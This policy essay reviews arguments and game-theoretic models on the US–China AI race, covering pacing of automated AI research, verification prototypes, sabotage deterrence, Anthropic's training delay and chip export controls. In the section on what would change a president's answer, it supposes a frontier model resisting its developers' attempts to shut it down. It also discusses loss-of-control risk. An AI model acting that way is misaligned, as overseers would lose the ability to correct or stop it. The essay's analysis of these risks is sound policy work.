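In July 2026, AI company employees signed a letter asking for the tools to slow automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. They wanted the option to slow down, which governments don't currently have, but did not ask anyone to use it immediately. They did not say what the tools should be.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) examined the reasoning behind the letter and found good evidence that companies are automating more of their research. In its view, the claims that this would be seriously dangerous and that pacing is a good response rest more on argument than on measurement. IFP still thinks the government should prepare, because the harm could be severe and because a frightened public might otherwise demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

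IFP also defines "pacing" more precisely. Governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were too dangerous. A company that began such research would have incentives to move chips and researchers to work that spreads the benefits of existing models or makes further research safer. Under this approach, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

A limit this selective would need inspection methods that do not yet exist. IFP argues that with present technology, governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres, and pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing". It reports that by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of verification.

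IFP therefore wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry that would build prototypes and eventually a data centre whose activities outsiders could verify. One proposal is a contest in which each team runs real AI work on its own small cluster of chips under a mock treaty. Teams would win prizes for breaking the treaty without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken it. IFP concedes that no contest would match the efforts of a determined intelligence service.

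The cost would be small compared with what companies spend on AI. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for testing prototypes would cost tens of millions of dollars. It cites Project Vela, the Pentagon programme for detecting nuclear explosions, as a precedent. Vela began in 1959, four years before the test ban, so American negotiators could draw on its early research.

None of this would limit any model. IFP also wants to extend the American lead by tightening chip controls and building power plants faster. Of all the steps short of a treaty, its plan would do the most to make one possible. The plan should appeal even to sceptics, because a serious attempt to build the tools might show that they don't work, and the president would then know not to rely on them. The main complication is that Beijing may distrust equipment the American government helped to design. IFP acknowledges this but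 thinks speed matters more than international support at this stage.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterring bids for superintelligence by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the great powers are already in this position, whether or not their governments recognize it.

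"Superintelligence Strategy" describes how a government might respond if it feared a rival was close to building superintelligence. It would begin with spying, and then hackers or insiders might secretly sabotage a training run. If that failed, the government could attack a data centre's power supply or cooling before resorting to missiles. To make these threats more predictable, the paper recommends that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to avoid attacking by mistake.

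A doctrine of deterring bids for superintelligence by threatening sabotage has some attraction for an American president. It requires neither a Senate vote nor trust in Chinese promises, and it would leave ordinary AI products alone. But the United States is ahead, so its companies would be the first targets. An administration that accepted the doctrine would be accepting that China might reasonably sabotage an American company.

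Detection is a serious difficulty. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what it is training. The decisive advance might come from a better algorithm, or from a group of models doing research on chips that had been running for years. A government that attacked too early would destroy a commercial project, but if it waited for certainty, it might act too late. Unlike a nuclear power retaliating after an attack, it would also have to strike first, based on an intelligence estimate.

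The other main objection is that sabotage could escalate. Engineers who found malicious code in an American training run would not know whether it was a limited warning or the start of a larger attack. The president would be under pressure to respond, and Beijing might expect that and prepare for it. There is no precedent for two nuclear powers repeatedly sabotaging projects that each considers vital.

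Past sabotage of nuclear programmes has usually delayed them without ending them. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put more money into a secret nuclear weapons programme. China, unlike Iran or Iraq at the time, could threaten an attacker with nuclear weapons.

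The threat of sabotage might push both governments towards a treaty, since inspections are less frightening than unexplained failures in a data centre. But it would also encourage them to hide their projects or put them underground, where inspectors would struggle to find them. Both the MIRI draft and Plan A keep some threat of destruction for enforcement, but the parties would first have agreed on limits, so a government would have a better idea of what might provoke an attack.

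### Slowing down alone

American companies could also slow down without waiting for China. In September, Amodei proposed a slowdown to give safety work time to catch up with AI's capabilities. He also wanted companies to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably.

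At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

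Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI. Amodei would like the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days. The purpose is to slow the cycle in which each model helps build a better one.

The argument that steps short of a treaty serve American interests is that the United States can give up a little of its lead for safety and still stay ahead. Slowing the American frontier would also slow China somewhat because, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier*, Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. Better security at Anthropic would protect the lead directly.

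The delays look very small, however. In his response for the AI Futures Project, Lifland estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, since other companies would keep working and Anthropic would continue its smaller-scale research. The estimate comes from a simplified model and could easily be wrong, but even if it were five times too low, the delay would be only about two weeks.

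Waiting periods do somewhat better because they recur with every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait would gain only about four months, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might gain a year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

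Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". If he is right, domestic restraint might be enough to protect Americans from American models, though they would still face some danger from Chinese ones. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the United States would need China's cooperation to avoid being overtaken.

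Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the company proposing it is winning. If Anthropic voluntarily delays, it binds nobody else and can end the delay whenever it likes.

Amodei also wants legislation. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* called in June for a regime like the one for aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. His November proposals would add limits on the speed of development. Such a law would bind every American frontier company but no laboratory in China.

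Slowing down first might weaken Washington's position in later negotiations, because China would already have a concession it might otherwise have given something up to get. With delays this short, the loss would be small. A law could be more useful, since it would meet Beijing's demand that the United States apply any rules to its own companies. It could also make a treaty easier to carry out, because Congress would already have given the government power over private AI developers.

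## Whether racing is in each country's interest

If racing is a country's best choice whatever its rival does, no treaty is likely to last, because each side will want to break it even while the other keeps it. Many opponents of a treaty believe countries developing AI are in this position. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any arms control deal would be very unstable close to superintelligence, since a country a few months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash wrote in a 2026 social media post that a country can fire back when under nuclear attack, but can't retaliate by starting to build its own superintelligence when its rival has just switched on a well-controlled one. Ash concluded that holding back makes no sense unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

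Formal models can show what a government would have to believe for racing to be its best choice, and some of those beliefs are less obvious than the conclusion that it should race. The models can't establish whether racing is actually in a country's interest.

### How a prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, presents a fairly simple model of two equal countries, each of which either develops AGI carefully or speeds up by neglecting safety. Exactly one gets there first. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance, and if only one speeds up, it is more likely to win. If either speeds up, both bear the added danger, whoever wins.

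Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, and that a careful country has a one-in-four chance of beating a fast one. Two careful countries each expect 6. If only one speeds up, it expects 8 and the other expects 4, before subtracting the cost of the danger. Here are the results when that cost is 1, with the American payoff first:

| Danger costs each country 1 | China is careful | China speeds up |
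|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US speeds up** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by speeding up whether China is careful (7 instead of 6) or speeds up too (5 instead of 3). The same is true for China, so both speed up and get 5, although each would get 6 if both were careful.

Now raise the cost of the danger to 3 and change nothing else:

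| Danger costs each country 3 | China is careful | China speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **US speeds up** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

This is a trust dilemma. The United States now prefers to be careful if China is careful (6 against 5), but it still prefers to speed up if China does (3 against 1). Both countries being careful is stable once they both expect it, and so is both speeding up.

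The change happens when the loss exceeds 2, which is what a country gains by speeding up alone (8 instead of 6). The loss can represent a small chance of something terrible, so a 10% chance of losing 30 counts as 3. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay replying to Ash, calculates that Ash's 50% threshold is right only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, a 10% risk is enough to make mutual restraint stable, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. One reader objected that the benefits of winning might be enormous too, and that a leader hoping to live far longer through superintelligence might accept a lot of risk. The ratio is therefore open to dispute, but a country can prefer a mutual pause without thinking catastrophe is likely.

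In a trust dilemma, each country still has to guess what the other will do. With the numbers in the second table, the United States should be careful only if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that China will be. If the danger were set at 10 instead of 3, a one-in-five chance would be enough. Verification therefore doesn't have to be perfect, and the more both sides fear a race, the less reliable it has to be. But if the danger only slightly outweighs the gain from racing, a president would need to be almost certain that China will be careful.

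Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make this point about imperfect verification as part of a broader argument against racing. They argue that if superintelligence would bring the decisive military advantage that supporters of a race expect, a race is also extremely dangerous. They warn of war and loss of control, and also that the United States could lose its democracy even if it won the race. The few people in charge of a system able to defeat China's armed forces would have much the same advantage over the rest of America, and a hurried, secret project would leave little room for Congress or the public to restrain them.

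This argument doesn't apply to someone who expects a large but not decisive advantage, though that person also has less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a sensible government builds superintelligence anyway. Washington thinks building it carries a 10% chance of losing control, while holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build it. It considers Chinese dominance just as bad as loss of control, so it builds. An agreement would reverse the decision if it cut the chance of Chinese development below 10%, so even a treaty that didn't fully prevent that development could be worth having.

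### When the leader should pause

The RAND model treats the two countries as equals, but the United States is ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for a leader and a follower. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap (Δ) is how far the leader is ahead in computing power, research and resources. Zero means the two are level.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, when it doesn't matter who wins, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
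- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) is how bad loss of control would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) is how unpredictable the race is. When it is low, even a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

Each country either pauses or races. A country that pauses takes every precaution, so if it wins, its system is safe. A country that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system and both countries suffer.

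Four outcomes are possible. If loss of control looks bad enough, each country pauses without needing a promise from the other. If it looks mild compared with losing the race, both race. In between, two outcomes are possible. One is a trust dilemma, in which each country will pause if it expects the other to. In the other, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the leader pauses because it has a good chance of winning anyway, while the follower races because it sees its only chance to overtake.

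A country's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is the country's own safety level and r is its rival's, each 1 for a pause and 0.85 for a race. If both make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a rival that pauses shifts the gap by 0.15 in the racer's favour.

Take a leader with a gap of 0.2, in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), and suppose the follower is racing. If the leader races too, it has an 88% chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If it pauses, its chance of winning falls to 62%, but the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6%, because only a win by the follower would now be dangerous. Which is better depends on C:

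| Cost of loss of control (C) | Leader's payoff from racing | Leader's payoff from pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

The leader should switch from racing to pausing alone when C reaches about 1.35. Safe defeat is worth 0 here, so the drop from safe defeat to loss of control is then about 1.35 times the drop from victory to safe defeat. A president who thinks human extinction is much worse than Chinese dominance would be well above that threshold and would pause, while one who thinks they are equally bad would race.

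The follower is much harder to persuade to pause. It has only a 12% chance of winning if both pause, but a 38% chance if it races against a leader that has paused. It joins the pause only when C reaches about 3.56. When C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses alone and its lead shrinks.

This counts against building a bigger lead before negotiating, as McGuire and Anthropic want to do. In the formulas, a bigger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. The trust dilemma, where a treaty would do the most good, appears only when the two countries are fairly close. With no gap and the other numbers unchanged, it covers every C from about 1.6 to 8.9, and with a gap of 0.2 it disappears. McGuire could answer that Beijing would fear what a far superior American system might do to it, which the formulas leave out because they model a single contest with one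 prize.

Changing the other variables can make both countries more willing to pause. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 rather than 1, the leader pauses at a C of 0.65 and the follower at 2.2. Doubling the uncertainty instead lowers the leader's threshold to 0.7 and the follower's to 1.6, because each is less sure that sprinting will benefit it.

Roussel and colleagues describe uncertainty partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it. A country that "pauses" in the model can still win, so the pause amounts to slow development with perfect safety. This is much closer to a flawless Plan A than to the MIRI draft, under which nobody would build superintelligence for decades. The model therefore provides little evidence about whether a long halt would be stable.

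### If the other side is already racing

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the prospect of a worse catastrophe does nothing to stop a race that has begun. If a disaster would ruin both countries whichever of them caused it, a government faces the same possible disaster whether it races or waits. The disaster therefore doesn't affect its choice, which depends only on the difference between winning and losing.

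The RAND tables show the same thing in the column where China speeds up. There the United States gains 2 by speeding up too, whether the danger lowers payoffs by 1 or 3. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which countries deploy a system even though they expect to end up worse off. The region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because the danger lowers the value of the outcome without changing anyone's choice. Tan also expects that smaller disasters, often called warning shots, would not slow the race, because the prize for winning would be as large as before.

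Tan's argument depends less on its mathematics than on the assumption that American restraint would do nothing to reduce the danger if China kept going. In Roussel and colleagues' model, restraint would reduce the danger a lot, because the leader might still win with a safe system. That model seems closer to the present situation. American companies build the most capable models, so for now they are the most likely to build one that nobody can control. If they slowed down, that danger would be lower until China caught up, and then Tan's argument would apply in full. The value of an American pause without China therefore depends on how long the American lead lasts.

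In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between companies over time, and they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster grows as the world's best AI system gets further ahead of that research. When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is moderate, they may settle into either racing or restraint, depending on what they expect of each other. When it is high, restraint is stable and mutual racing no longer is. Greater risk does slow the race in this model, because the leader's choices determine how large the risk is.

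But in this model, the United States would lose its lead by holding back. The leader stops once its capabilities are far enough ahead of safety, while the follower keeps racing until it draws level, and both hold back only after that. A treaty could in principle do better by slowing both countries at once, as long as China accepted staying behind.

Tan thinks requiring the winner to share the benefits can stop a race, because coming second would be less frightening and there would be less reason to rush. A treaty might guarantee both countries access to the medical and economic benefits of whatever either one built. Tan also thinks verification would slow the race during development but might fail at the end, when one side is close enough to try a final sprint, and that shared benefits would make such a sprint less tempting. However, this arrangement would depend on the winning country keeping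 its promise after it had won.

### Whether it helps to know how the rival is doing

Inspections would show each government how far the other had got, and early work suggested that this could make a race more dangerous, because a team that finds a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team can trade safety for speed and the highest score wins. In one case, there are two teams, each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, and cutting safety can make up for even the largest difference in ability. The chance of disaster is then 50% if neither team knows either team's ability, and 67% if each knows its own or if both are public.

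More teams usually raise the risk of disaster. In the case of total ignorance, having five teams instead of two raises it to 80%. Less hostility always lowers the risk. If the two teams minded each other's victory only half as much, the risk in the same case would be zero.

In that model the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, which partly reverses the result. Countries that learn about each other's abilities may find that they are nearly even and drop their precautions, or that they are far apart and feel less pressure to take risks. When luck matters a lot, the second effect is larger, and public knowledge of both sides' abilities is safer than each side knowing only its own. When a small lead almost decides the race, the first effect is larger and public knowledge is more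 dangerous.

The effort to build the first atomic bomb shows how ignorance can make a race worse. American scientists feared that Germany was ahead. Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to act, later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

None of this is a strong reason to avoid inspections under a treaty. Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues both describe countries that learn about each other while free to race without limits. A treaty would set limits, and inspections would mainly serve to show that the other side was keeping them. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest systems for a while, because a company that stops holding back can build a larger lead before anyone responds. The worst arrangement would probably be one that revealed a close race and limited nothing,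 and a dialogue about testing could gradually become that.

### Whose estimate of the risk counts

Governments act on the dangers they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see AI as dangerous. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed. They also cite a statement from the same year in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind and leading researchers compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A 2023 YouGov poll found 43% of respondents at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. Governments then responded with Biden's executive order, a declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park in Britain, and new institutes for AI safety.

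More recent polls also show a worried public, including two cited in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. In a Yahoo News/YouGov poll from October 2025, 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. In a Pew survey from February 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. The two YouGov questions are different, so the increase from 43% to 53% doesn't measure a change in opinion. Opinion in the industry has moved more clearly. Besides Altman and Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's September call for pacing, as Fudenberg and Koh note.

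Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the US government's AI Action Plan was titled "Winning the Race". The administration now seems to take the risk seriously enough to discuss it with China, but apparently not seriously enough to limit development, since Trump opposes strong regulation. Xi has called for human control over AI, but outsiders can infer little from this about what he would give up for it.

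Using this evidence in Roussel and colleagues' model raises another problem. Polls mostly measure how likely people think a disaster is, but the model fixes the likelihood at 15%, and the variable that is supposed to be rising, C, is how bad a disaster would be. Roussel and colleagues assumed the 15% after looking at surveys in which the median forecast for extinction is often around 5%, but in which 38% to 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad.

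A higher risk makes the leader less willing to pause alone, though it makes the follower more willing to match a pause. With the same gap, winner's advantage and uncertainty as before, a 5% risk would make the leader pause against a racing follower at a C of about 0.5, while the follower would match a pause only from 5.9. At 30%, the leader would keep racing until 4.3, and the follower would match a pause from 1.8. The leader becomes less willing because the same number sets both risk and speed. A country that takes twice the risk also gets twice the extra speed, which makes a reckless rival harder to beat. In reality, people could discover that AI is more dangerous without discovering that carelessness is faster. The RAND model separates risk from speed, and in that model a higher perceived risk always favours restraint.

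The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose Washington puts C at 5 and Beijing puts it at 2. In the worked example above, the United States would pause and China would race, even if the Americans sincerely explained their fears. The reverse could happen if Beijing is more afraid than Washington of a technology that might escape the Party's control. Hostility also affects the country that is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races for risky technologies, concludes that when rivals are only moderately hostile, that country doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

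Neither government has a single set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president facing an election may favour short-term decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. Companies also have their own reasons to race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the market is large enough, companies will race towards AGI even though each expects to lose by reaching it, and that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts effort from safety to speed. American companies could therefore keep racing even if the president decided that racing was against the national interest.

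### What would change a president's answer

Bessent's reason for not pausing was that "the Chinese won't pause." That reason fits a trust dilemma, in which a country races because it doesn't trust the other side to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, the United States would race whatever China did. If Bessent meant it literally, the administration needs evidence about China more than it needs further evidence about the dangers of AI. Beijing could provide such evidence by allowing inspectors into a large data centre or holding back a model that its companies wanted to release. With the numbers in the second RAND table, a president who put the chance of Chinese restraint at 50% would race and one who put it at 70% would not. The discovery of a secret Chinese training project would lower that estimate, perhaps for years.

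A president who would race even if China had stopped would need a different kind of evidence to change course. One example is a frontier model that, outside a test, resisted its developers' attempts to shut it down, which would raise the expected harm from racing. Proof that developers could reliably control such systems would lower that expected harm and strengthen the case for racing. Evidence that a country could survive coming second could also change the president's mind. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would hold, the runner-up would remain secure. In the RAND model, raising the value of second place from 2 to 6 halves the gain from speeding up alone, so half as much danger is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

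A safety warning may speed up a race instead of slowing it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a laboratory that publishes proof of a dangerous capability. Its competitor learns that the danger is real, which is a reason for caution, but also that the laboratory has probably made progress, which is a reason to hurry. If the second reason outweighs the first, the warning speeds up the race. Soon after Anthropic announced in April that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, OpenAI expanded its own programme giving trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools, though Ding says the public record can't show that one caused the other. Beijing could read an American warning in the same way. A finding is more likely to slow both countries if Chinese researchers can reproduce it on their own models, because they then don't have to take an American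 company's word for the danger.

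## How large the American lead is and whether export controls can keep it

A president who limited American AI would risk the country's lead over China. Published estimates of that lead range from about two to ten months. Its size also matters for bargaining, since Roussel and colleagues' model and McGuire's argument lead to opposite conclusions about whether a wide gap would make Beijing more willing to accept limits.

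### How many months

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far the best open-weight model trailed publicly available closed models by finding when one of them first matched its score on Artificial Analysis's index of capability tests. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that score, 93 days earlier.

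That figure depends a lot on the date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since, because nobody has released a better open model. It would be 52 days if measured to 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only one American model scored higher than Kimi at that point on another of Artificial Analysis's indexes.

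The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open model was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated company network, where it had to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence.

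Results also differ because developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not. DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the American frontier in April. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from the US government's NIST, included non-public questions and put it eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Raschka's three months may therefore understate the lead.

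How large the American lead appears depends on the test, as two reports in July show. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, had overtaken Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a popular ranking of text models. Six days later, British and American government testers published results on Kimi K3's hacking ability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the model scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. The results are compatible because a model can write as well as a recent American flagship and still be much worse at breaking into computers.

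Scher and colleagues estimate that China would catch up with a paused United States in around six months, which is in the middle of the range. Catch-up time is slightly different from the size of the lead, because a follower that learns from the leader might slow down once the leader stopped.

The test-based figures all exclude unreleased models. American developers probably have more of these because they have more compute, so the true lead may be longer than the public one. Most of the figures also compare open models with closed ones, so they would exclude a better Chinese model if its developer kept it closed.

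Tests of models also provide little evidence of how well a country's factories, hospitals and armed forces use them. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, so it may be better placed than the United States to use AI in manufacturing.

### Who has the chips

The American lead in compute is much larger and easier to see. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese companies can use more than this share because they also rent compute abroad. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China and has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 7% of the capacity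 of the largest American data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

National shares of AI compute exaggerate the gap at the frontier, however, because frontier labs probably don't use most of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's figures on smuggling imply that all of China had about 2 million at the end of 2025. If Beijing had put every AI chip in the country into a single project, it would have had slightly more compute than OpenAI alone. That would have been enough to compete, but it would have greatly harmed the rest of the Chinese economy.

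### How the controls work

The main alternative to a treaty is to try to stop China from getting advanced AI chips. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has required licences to sell them to China. It also restricts the tools used to make such chips and the special memory they use. The rules extend to many foreign-made products that depend on American technology.

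The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened the controls this year. In January it made Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but no longer the company's best, easier to sell to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security used to presume it would refuse licences for such chips and now decides case by case. An independent laboratory must test each shipment. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) also limits China and Macau together to half as many of a given chip as customers in the United States receive.

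This limit could still allow very large sales. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028. Under the rule, Nvidia could export that many only if American customers bought six million. But the limit rises with American sales, and it does not depend on how much computing power China already has.

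The rule that took effect on 19 November covers rented computing. Chinese companies can train models on chips they don't own, and data centres in south-east Asia have readily rented to them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far below what frontier training requires. Linked data centres count as one.

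Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, though many American companies operating there are exempt. Morrison Foerster does not list the H200 limit among the rule's main changes.

The new rule leaves at least one gap. It requires a licence to move chips but not to rent them, so it does not clearly cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a Virginia data centre. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to control remote access directly, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

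### How much gets through

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. Epoch AI made one estimate from allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from the number of dealers reselling them inside China. Every smuggled chip should appear in both estimates, and they overlap substantially. Epoch's median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

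Trade records also suggest that servers are being diverted. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. There is much less proof of individual diversions. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in records covering only six months.

Enforcement also depends on politics. The government suspects a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. In November 2026 Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. According to ABC News, Trump then suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. A president who wants good relations with China has a reason to go easy on smugglers,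 and would have the same reason to overlook a treaty violation.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, doesn't require smuggled chips. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

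Sources disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese developers. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) argues that recent events refute the American view. After American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, Chinese developers released nothing impressive for two months, which critics took to confirm that they had only been copying. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was clearly better than K3. Moonshot attributes K3's progress to original designs, including a new method for adjusting the model during training. This is fair evidence that Moonshot can improve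 without copying, but it doesn't show that Moonshot stopped copying. The company could have collected American models' answers before the defences were strengthened, or found ways around them afterwards.

China's own chips are the weakest part of its position. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The 1% figure reflects Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and will get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip built that way is not due until 2030.

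### A growing lead or a shrinking one

People who prefer export controls to a treaty can cite these chip figures. If Huawei falls further behind while models need ever more compute, China should find it harder to keep up. A treaty signed in 2027 would then stop American companies just as their advantage was about to produce results. The November rule strengthens this case because it closes a route that Chinese companies have depended on.

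After four years of export controls, the gap in model capabilities has not clearly widened so far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and the gap narrowed on AISI's cyber tests. If knowledge spreads this fast, the lead will never be worth much more than it is now, and Washington should use it to bargain while the lead lasts.

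Supporters of controls can reasonably answer that companies trained today's Chinese models partly on chips they smuggled, rented or bought before the rules tightened, so the effect of a shortage could take another year or two to appear. The gap might also have closed completely without the controls. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which suggests it has grown a little since.

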